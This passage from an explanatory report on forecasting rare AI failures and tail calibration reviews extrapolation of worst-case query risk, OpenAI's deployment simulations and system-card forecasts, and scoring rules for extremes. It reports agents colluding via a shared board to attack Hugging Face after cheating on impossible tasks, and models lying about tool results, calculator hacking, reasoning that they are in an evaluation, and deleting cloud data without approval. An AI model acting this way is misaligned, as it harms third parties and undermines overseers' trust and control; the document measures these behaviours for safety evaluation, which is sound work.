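Even if the tail were perfectly straight, ten scores would determine its slope poorly. The most efficient estimate would have a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, suppose the level of the top 1-in-1,000 query is known exactly and only the slope beyond it is uncertain. Changing the slope by one standard error moves the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query from 1.7% to either 0.5% or 4.4%. Two standard errors give a range from 0.1% to 9%. Jones and colleagues do not put error bars on their forecasts and leave them to future work.

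Fitting more points would reduce this noise, but the extra points would come from further down the distribution, where the tail may have a different slope. A larger evaluation is better, although sampling each query repeatedly takes a lot of compute. The method needs at least ten queries with estimated probabilities above zero, because a probability of zero has a score of minus infinity. For substances where 100 answers per query produced fewer than ten such queries, Jones and colleagues had to sample 500 answers per query.

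The longest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was from 100 queries to 90,000. Their aggregate-risk tests went up to 500,000 queries, but they drew these repeatedly from the same 100,000, so the tests contained no query rarer than one in 100,000. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six factors of ten, about twice as many as their longest test, although they argue that forecasting for billions of queries requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. They also found that overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

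### Queries of a kind the evaluation lacks

A more serious problem arises if large deployments include a kind of query that small evaluations miss. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that works half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 5% chance of including the trick. A deployment of 100,000 would include it about five times and produce two or three failures. If the evaluation misses the trick and the other queries follow the worked example, the forecast for the worst query is still 1.7%, because the ten highest scores all come from queries without the trick.

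Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates of risk on real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst deployment prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. That forecast extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050, and they had split the prompts at random, so a change in users cannot explain the error.

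Jones and colleagues mostly found overestimates, and the difference may come from the queries. They generated all their queries about a given substance from a single prompt, whereas WildChat's queries come from many people with different purposes. If so, underestimates would be more common in real deployments than in their results.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecaster cannot always solve this, because a model's behaviour on common queries may carry too little information to predict its behaviour on rare ones. They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures lie on the line. In two artificial settings, a game in which a model must keep a password secret and a grid with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. It also reduced worst-case risk at least about as much as training the model directly to reduce risk. However, the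 training uses a large set of queries to stand in for deployment, and a developer cannot include a dangerous kind of query they have never seen.

Users' behavior can also change after the evaluation. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. If users send all the risky queries ten times as often, the effect is the same as making the deployment ten times as large, and the forecast in the worked example rises from 1.7% to 6.5%. Attackers who invent new kinds of query are much harder to account for. Developers can reduce the mismatch between evaluation and deployment queries by drawing test queries from recent conversations, and OpenAI has measured how much this mismatch matters in real traffic.

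### Failures with a common cause

The formula for aggregate risk is correct only if failures are independent once the queries are fixed. Failures in single answers to unrelated users may be nearly independent, but agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can affect one another.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which OpenAI gave outside researchers access to its records, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before it began quickly joined the attack.

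The agents shared several causes of failure. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat, and they read each other's ideas and requests on the board. Most were probably also copies of one model. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the second model involved.

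An evaluation that ran each agent alone could not have measured the probability that an agent would join the attack, because there would have been no board and no attack. The 90% figure describes only agents that had already found the board, and the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. METR relied heavily on AI models to classify the records, so the counts are approximate.

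A simplified example shows how dependence between agents affects the forecast. Suppose an evaluation runs 1,200 agents at a time. In one run out of 1,000, a shared fault gives each agent a 60% chance of misbehaving. No agent misbehaves in the other 999 runs. The average probability per agent is therefore 0.06%. The table compares the true risk with the risk calculated from that average by the formula that assumes independence.

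| Per run of 1,200 agents | Independent formula | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Chance of at least one | 51% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 100 or more | Practically zero | 0.1% |

In this example, the formula that assumes independent failures greatly overstates the chance of at least one failure and misses the possibility of hundreds at once. It is therefore too pessimistic if a single failure would be a catastrophe, and too optimistic if the system can withstand a few misbehaving agents but not 700 working together.

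Dependence also makes tests with no failures less informative, as it does with near-duplicate prompts. In the example, there is a 61% chance that 500 runs in a row produce no failures. A developer who then applied the rule of three by counting 600,000 agents instead of 500 runs would put the failure rate below 5 per million agents, when the true average is 600 per million.

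## How well have forecasts made before release matched behaviour after it?

Jones and colleagues tested their extrapolations mostly on queries that a language model had written. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a method they call deployment simulation to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and then measured how often the models did.

### Replaying old conversations

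The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit, and add any that turn up to the list of tracked behaviours.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each behaviour. The share of new answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
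5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The prompts appear in the proportions in which users sent them, and the model gets few hints that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A GPT-5 grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine mostly concern misaligned conduct, such as lying about a tool's results. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, programs that call the model directly, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files.

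The forecast and the outcome come from the same graders, so a match shows only that the graders flagged about as many answers before release as after it. If the behaviour is very rare, most of the flags both before and after release could be false positives.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers ran the simulations retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

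### Forecast and observed rates

Across three models and 20 categories, the 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, for example a forecast of 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the observed rate is 10. It says the largest errors can be roughly ten times greater.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

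| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Multiplicative error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Reasoning that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
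| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, an increase nobody could have foreseen from GPT-5.2's record. It also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

The correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence that the simulation is worth running. Some of these behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are also close, at 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the repeated rates. The repeated rates were wrong by more than a factor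 of two in seven categories, compared with five for the simulation, but their worst error was a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

### Tests against simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues had planned to compare the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One repeats the previous model's rate. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For each of nine categories, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores on these prompts to their production rates, then used that line to convert GPT-5.4's score into a rate.

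They scored all forecasts by binomial log-likelihood and used a sign-flip test to compare them. If neither method is better, the difference in score for each category is equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore reverses the signs of these differences in every possible combination, and the p-value is the fraction of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average does. Nine categories give 512 combinations. In the final analysis against the Challenging Prompts, 24 of them favoured the simulation at least that strongly, which gives a p-value of 0.047.

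| GPT-5.4 forecasts | p-value against previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that the researchers made before release did not convincingly beat either alternative. The April forecasts did better, but the comparison contained two mistakes. An error in the code had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting that rate accounts for the whole shift from 0.20 to 0.66. Williams and colleagues do not count the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

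The Challenging Prompts are also a weak baseline. On the same nine categories, using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have improved on them by about 95% as much as the simulation did. For non-violent wrongdoing, for example, the prompts produced no failures, which the fitted line converted into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

The average score depends heavily on a few common behaviours, so the p-value of 0.66 does not show that the simulation is useless. Excluding fabricated facts, the simulation would have scored better than the previous rates, but its score would have been much worse without lying about tools, which it predicted well.

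Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 others. The categories with these larger changes matter most to a developer, but selecting them by size of change puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, because it must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one. Nobody knows before release which categories will be in this group.

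A developer could combine both sources by multiplying GPT-5.2's observed rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's simulated rate. Any bias that scales both simulated rates equally then cancels. Williams and colleagues list simulated rates for both models in the nine categories with Challenging Prompts. In those categories, the combined forecast would have had a median error of 1.24, compared with 1.49 for the simulation alone and 1.38 for GPT-5.2's observed rate alone. This calculation was made in hindsight on only nine categories, so the method would need a test on a future release.

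### More common or less?

For some decisions, a developer may only need to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported these percentages, but not the failure to beat the previous model's rates.

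Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts are ties, because no model gave an extremist answer to any of the prompts and the score could not change. Without those ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation had no advantage when changes were smaller. It was right in 8 of 14 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 9, about what coin flips would achieve.

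The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's answers. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten cases. The audit of real conversations found nothing new. This supports the prediction if the audit notices every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, but the evidence for that is weak. The researchers give one example, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

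### The test environment and the traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because users of the new model start different conversations. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after release, this time on conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

forecast / observed rate = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / observed rate).

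The first factor reflects the change in traffic, with the model and simulated setting held fixed, and the second reflects the test environment, with the model and traffic held fixed. The factors can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the old traffic inflates it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Flaws in the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, a behaviour that depends on a browser tool. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed it.

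Sampling error cannot explain this miss. If the researchers used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about three simulated cases. The exact 95% interval for three cases has an upper limit of 4.4 per 100,000, an eighth of the observed rate. A developer who had published that interval with the forecast would have been overconfident, because the interval accounts only for sampling error.

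The small traffic error is encouraging, but it comes from one modest upgrade, and users probably asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in a model's capabilities. They also suspect that they should have used only the most recent conversations, because rates often drifted within a single deployment.

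### Public conversations and agents

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether conversations from the public WildChat collection could take its place. They used five OpenAI models' answers to these conversations to forecast the models' production rates in 19 categories. The correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent private conversations on three models and found average errors of 2.44 and 1.75, respectively.

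That is better than one might expect from the data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. But a factor of 11 is a wide margin for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better in a category and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

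The forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. They may have calculated the 37 from raw ratios, which become very large when a count is close to zero. It is still plausible that the forecasts were worse for these behaviours, because short chats from 2023 contain few of the situations in which an agent could misbehave.

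The WildChat study checks the original study with different conversations, but is not an independent replication. Both of its authors worked on the original, it again uses OpenAI's graders, and only OpenAI can measure the production rates.

Agents are also harder to simulate with private data. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to generate the tools' responses. They tested this on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. This second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

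They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and the simulated ending of each task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A perfect simulation would score 50%. But this percentage mostly reflects ordinary tasks. If an agent deletes important files only after an unusual error message, the simulation could pass this test and still get the rate of deletions badly wrong.

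### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 0.056% of the model's answers, or 56 per 100,000, would violate OpenAI's harassment policy if no other safeguards were in place. OpenAI called the method experimental and said the estimates sometimes had significant biases.

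In the next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI says it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed the simulation so much that the new production rates were no longer comparable. It promises to prioritise such comparisons in future.

In the new card, OpenAI forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models covered. This is less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Most of the gap probably comes from the new way of measuring. To keep a forecast checkable, a developer would have to preserve the old graders and software and run them again after release.

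OpenAI reports that when the new simulation replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, its median error in reproducing the model's production rates was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures include only error from the test environment and not from the change in traffic, so the error of a real forecast could be larger.

The card also lists changes between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that seem too large to be due to chance, such as a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one category in ten could appear on the list even if nothing had changed.

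For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI says that monitoring of real internal use showed increases "of similar magnitude". This is a qualified success for the method, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was not purely a forecast from the old model's traffic.

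OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares the two models on the same tasks and does not by itself forecast how often outside users will encounter such behaviour.

### One failure in ten million

The rarest behaviour in the GPT-5.4 comparison occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 answers, so the study provides no direct evidence about failures a hundred or a thousand times rarer.

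A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The measured rate will be at least ten times too high if the failure appears, and five times too high after Jeffreys smoothing if it doesn't.

Checking the forecast afterwards would probably not reveal the problem. If the researchers also graded 1 million real conversations, there is an 82% chance that neither sample would contain the failure. Both smoothed rates would then be half a case per million, so the multiplicative error would be exactly 1, the score for a perfect forecast.

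Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future versions. Researchers would sort old conversations by how likely they seem to lead to the failure, replay more of the risky ones, and then correct for the oversampling. For example, a classifier that takes little compute could pick the riskiest 0.1% of 100 million old conversations. If the overall failure rate is one in 10 million and every failure falls in this group, the rate within the group is 1 in 10,000, and replaying all 100,000 conversations would produce about ten failures. Multiplying the measured rate by the group's share of traffic gives the overall rate, using a thousandth of the answers that plain replay would need.

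The estimate depends on the classifier. Suppose the researchers also replay 900,000 conversations that it labelled safe, and see no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 3.3 per million, 33 times the overall rate in the example. As with importance sampling, the estimate would be valid only for the kinds of failure the method finds.

Stratified sampling also cannot help with failures that depend on a new ability or tool if no old conversation would lead the model to use it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend investing in other tests aimed at such risks.

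## What does it mean for a forecast to be calibrated in the tail?

Production rates, like those OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4, measure how often something happens. When the outcome is a magnitude, such as rainfall or a financial loss, the forecaster states a whole probability distribution. Most of that distribution can be right while the probabilities of extreme values are wrong by a factor of thousands.

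Suppose a quantity follows a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails, but a forecaster uses a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Forecast chance of exceeding | True chance | True / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.16% | 5,600 |

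At five standard deviations, the forecast probability is about 3 in 10 million, but the true probability is about 1.6 in 1,000. The most common check on such forecasts, counting how many outcomes fall inside the 95% interval, would not reveal this error. The interval contains 95.7% of outcomes, so about 43 in 1,000 fall outside it instead of 50, a difference that often arises by chance.

### The forecaster's dilemma

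*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts of extremes only by the extreme events that happened rewards exaggeration.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening on each of 1,000 occasions, and it happens on ten of them. A correct forecaster always says 1%, and an alarmist always says 90%. On the ten disasters alone, the average Brier penalty is 0.98 for the correct forecaster and 0.01 for the alarmist. Over all 1,000 occasions, it is 0.0099 for the correct forecaster and 0.80 for the alarmist.

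The same reversal occurs with forecasts of a magnitude. A common score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the Brier penalty for one yes-or-no question, whether the outcome is at most z, added up over every threshold z.

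In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean μ that changes from one occasion to the next. The simulation scores three forecasters, and lower scores are better. The perfect forecaster knows μ. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
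|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst record overall but the best one on the highest outcomes. This happens because multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome changes the forecast with the best expected score from the true density g(y) to one proportional to w(y)g(y). When only outcomes above a threshold count, forecasters get the best expected score by claiming that the outcome is certain to exceed the threshold.

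Real forecasters can be punished severely when an event they considered unlikely happens. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. One earthquake isn't enough to show that seismologists' earlier estimate of about 1 in 1,000 was wrong.

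Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by checking every case where a forecaster gave a disaster at least a 10% chance. The dilemma also weakens when outcomes are highly predictable. In the simulation, the extremist loses even on the highest outcomes once μ determines most of the result.

### Threshold-weighted scores

An evaluator who cares most about extremes can put the weight on the threshold z instead of the outcome y:

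threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

If w(z) is 1 above some high level and 0 below it, the score evaluates only the forecast probabilities of high values, but it does so on every occasion, including the many when nothing unusual happened. Each false alarm now worsens the extremist's score. In the last column of the table, the perfect forecaster is again first and the extremist last. The score remains proper, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate.

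But weighting does not make up for a shortage of extreme events. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could identify a normal distribution as the true one when the alternative was a heavier-tailed t-distribution. Their samples were sized to have about five outcomes in the tail. The ordinary log score, applied to all the data, did about as well as the weighted scores or better, and its advantage was large at the most extreme thresholds. This follows from a theorem by Neyman and Pearson. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they assigned to all the outcomes, which is almost what the log score does.

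### The limits of proper scores

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more basic limit that applies to any proper score with finite expected values, weighted or not. If some permitted forecast has a heavier tail than the true distribution, and forecasters may mix distributions, then a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

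The proof mixes a little of the heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose the true distribution is normal, and a forecaster gives it 99.9% of the weight and gives the t-distribution above the other 0.1%. At five standard deviations, the forecast probability is about seven times too high. At ten, it is 2 in 10 million, whereas the true probability is 8 in 10²⁴. Yet the mixture gives every possible outcome at least 99.9% of its true density, so its log score can never be more than about 0.001 nats worse than the true distribution's. Giving the t-distribution less weight would reduce this difference, but the tail would still be wrong far enough out.

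The result means that a forecast's tail may be badly wrong no matter how close its expected score is to the best possible. Under a strictly proper score, only the true distribution achieves the best expected score, so any particular wrong forecast does worse on average and could eventually be detected with enough outcomes. If the difference in expected score is small, detecting it may take far more outcomes than anyone will ever collect.

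The result also doesn't affect forecasts for a fixed threshold. The Brier and log scores still work for the probability of a loss above $1 billion, subject to the sample sizes discussed earlier. Brehmer and Strokorb note that scoring functions work better for high quantiles, such as the loss exceeded once in 100 years, than for the tail's shape ξ, and these quantiles are often what people need. They prove that no scoring function has its best expected value only at the true ξ. This is because a mixture of heavy-tailed distributions has the ξ of its heaviest-tailed component, however small that component's share, while expected scores change only gradually with the share.

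The proof concerns tails that are too heavy, but tails that are too light are usually more dangerous, and they can also score almost perfectly under the CRPS. A forecast's expected extra penalty is the integral of (F(z) − G(z))², the squared difference between the forecast and true distribution functions. If the forecast is exact up to the threshold that outcomes exceed with probability one in a million, but too light beyond it, the squared difference is at most one in a trillion at every higher threshold.

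Using several scores together does not solve the problem. Allen and colleagues prove that if a collection of proper scores guaranteed a minimum penalty for every forecast tail heavier than the true one, its penalties could be arbitrarily large when the true tail was heavier than forecast. Such a collection could not sensibly rank two imperfect forecasts. Allen and colleagues instead propose checking calibration in the tail directly.

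### The probability integral transform

Gneiting and colleagues checked calibration in their simulations with the probability integral transform, or PIT. The PIT is F(Y), the probability that the forecast F gave to values at or below the outcome Y. When forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 0 and 1 when forecasts are too narrow, and in the middle when forecasts are too wide.

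Forecasts can have evenly spread PIT values and still be badly calibrated in the tail. Allen and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and forecasts a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 after heads, or from 0 to 2 after tails. Heads produces PIT values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and tails produces values spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, so together they are spread evenly from 0 to 1. But her average forecast probability for an outcome above 0.99 is 25.5%, while the true probability is 1%.

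### Occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by two conditions, which must hold as the threshold t rises towards the highest possible outcome.

The first concerns occurrence. The occurrence ratio is

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)],

the true frequency of outcomes above t divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding t. It should approach 1. Given a record of forecasts, researchers estimate it by counting the outcomes above t and dividing by the sum of the forecast probabilities. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts were too low.

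The severity condition concerns only the outcomes above t. For each of these, the excess PIT is

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The excess PIT, Z, is the forecast probability that the outcome would be no larger than it was, given that it exceeded t. Suppose t is $100 million, and a forecaster gives a 2% chance to a loss above t and a 0.5% chance to one above $300 million. If the loss turns out to be $300 million, Z is (0.995 − 0.98)/0.02, or 0.75. Under the severity condition, the excess PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that P(Z ≤ u | Y > t) approaches u for every u in that range.

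The combined ratio puts both conditions into one formula:

R(u) = P(Z ≤ u and Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)].

The combined ratio R(u) equals the occurrence ratio multiplied by the share of excess PITs at or below u. A forecast is tail calibrated if R(u) approaches u for every u as t rises, so a plot of R(u) against u should approach the diagonal. At u = 1, R(u) equals the occurrence ratio.

### Why both conditions are needed

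A forecaster can predict the size of disasters perfectly and still misjudge how often they happen. Suppose that, for every loss at or above some threshold, the forecast probability of exceeding that loss is a hundredth of the true probability. The factor of 100 cancels in the excess PIT, so the severity condition holds exactly, but the occurrence ratio is 100.

The opposite failure requires forecasts that vary from one occasion to the next. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed forecaster" who uses the right kind of distribution but has the wrong information, like a weather service that shuffles excellent forecasts among the days. On each occasion, the outcome follows an exponential distribution with a random rate Δ₁, and a lower rate makes large outcomes more likely. The forecaster states an exponential distribution with a rate Δ₂, which has the same distribution as Δ₁ but is independent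 of it.

The forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is exactly right when averaged over many occasions, so the occurrence ratio is always 1. But large outcomes mostly occur when Δ₁ is low, and the forecaster does not know when Δ₁ is low. If the rates vary moderately (a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/4), about half of the outcomes above the 1-in-150 level exceed the forecast's 90th percentile for excesses, instead of a tenth. This share approaches 100% as the threshold rises.

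Forecasts can meet both conditions and still be bad. In another example from Allen and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the forecaster states 1.5 times or half the true probability of each extreme. The errors cancel on average and the excesses have the right distribution, so the forecasts are tail calibrated even though every one of them is wrong. Grouping the forecasts by stated probability reveals the problem, because the occurrence ratio is 2/3 when the probability is overstated and 2 when it is understated. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the diagnostics within groups, either of similar forecasts or of occasions that looked alike beforehand, though each group then has fewer extremes to count.

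### A worked case

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities of passing some high threshold add up to 20 over several years, and outcomes pass it 30 times. In 9 of those 30 cases, the outcome exceeds the threshold by more than the forecast's 90th percentile for the size of the excess, where we would expect 3.

The occurrence ratio is 30/20, so extremes happened 1.5 times as often as forecast. The forecast severity is also too low, since 30% of the excesses fall in what should be the top 10%. These errors multiply, because the original forecasts imply 20 × 10%, or 2, outcomes this severe, and there were 9, which is 4.5 times as many. Someone who had built flood defences to that level would care much more about the 4.5 than the 1.5.

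If the outcomes are independent, a calibrated forecaster would see 30 or more exceedances about 2% of the time, and 9 or more of 30 excesses in the top tenth about 0.2% of the time. The evidence of miscalibration is therefore stronger for severity than for frequency, although it comes from fewer events. Both pieces of evidence would be much weaker if the 30 exceedances came from four or five storms.

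The combined ratio partly hides these errors because too many exceedances raise the curve while too many severe ones lower it. At u = 0.9 the ratio is 21/20, or 1.05, not far above the target of 0.9. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, argue that this ratio can be hard to interpret. They instead multiply the occurrence ratio by a quantile of the excess PITs, so that underestimating either frequency or severity raises the curve. In the example, 70% of the excess PITs are at or below 0.9, so their measure at u = 0.7 is 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, almost twice its target.

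### Rain in central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied their diagnostics to 81,548 one-day forecasts of precipitation at 112 weather stations in 2017 and 2018. They compared four methods:

- The raw ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which consists of 51 simulations of the next day's weather. It gives no chance to anything above its highest member, although even an ideal ensemble of this size would see the outcome exceed every member about once in 52 forecasts.
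- A smoothed version, which replaces the 51 values with a logistic distribution, using their mean as its location parameter and their standard deviation as its scale parameter.
- Two versions with post-processing, a statistical correction based on past forecasts and outcomes. One uses a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, the family that contains all three limits for maxima. (All three fitted distributions allow for dry days.)

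The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier measurements. The raw ensemble was too narrow overall and strongly miscalibrated in the tail, increasingly so at higher thresholds. Smoothing improved calibration in the tail but worsened it overall.

Both corrected versions looked well calibrated on the ordinary PIT check, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the extreme value version's. But the logistic version's tail was far too light, while the extreme value version was close to calibrated in the tail. A weather service that chose by CRPS would have picked the version with unreliable forecasts of extremes.

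Allen and colleagues also tested each condition separately. Every method except the extreme value version failed both tests at 10 and 15 mm, with p-values of practically zero. The table gives the p-values for the extreme value version, and small values are evidence of miscalibration.

| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

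The paper describes the extreme value version as tail calibrated, which is a little generous, since it fails one test at each threshold at the usual 5% level. However, the tests assume independent outcomes, and neighbouring stations often get rain from the same weather system. That makes the p-values too small, so the evidence against this version is weaker than it looks. The other methods failed by so much that they would probably still fail after correcting for this dependence.

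### Choosing a threshold

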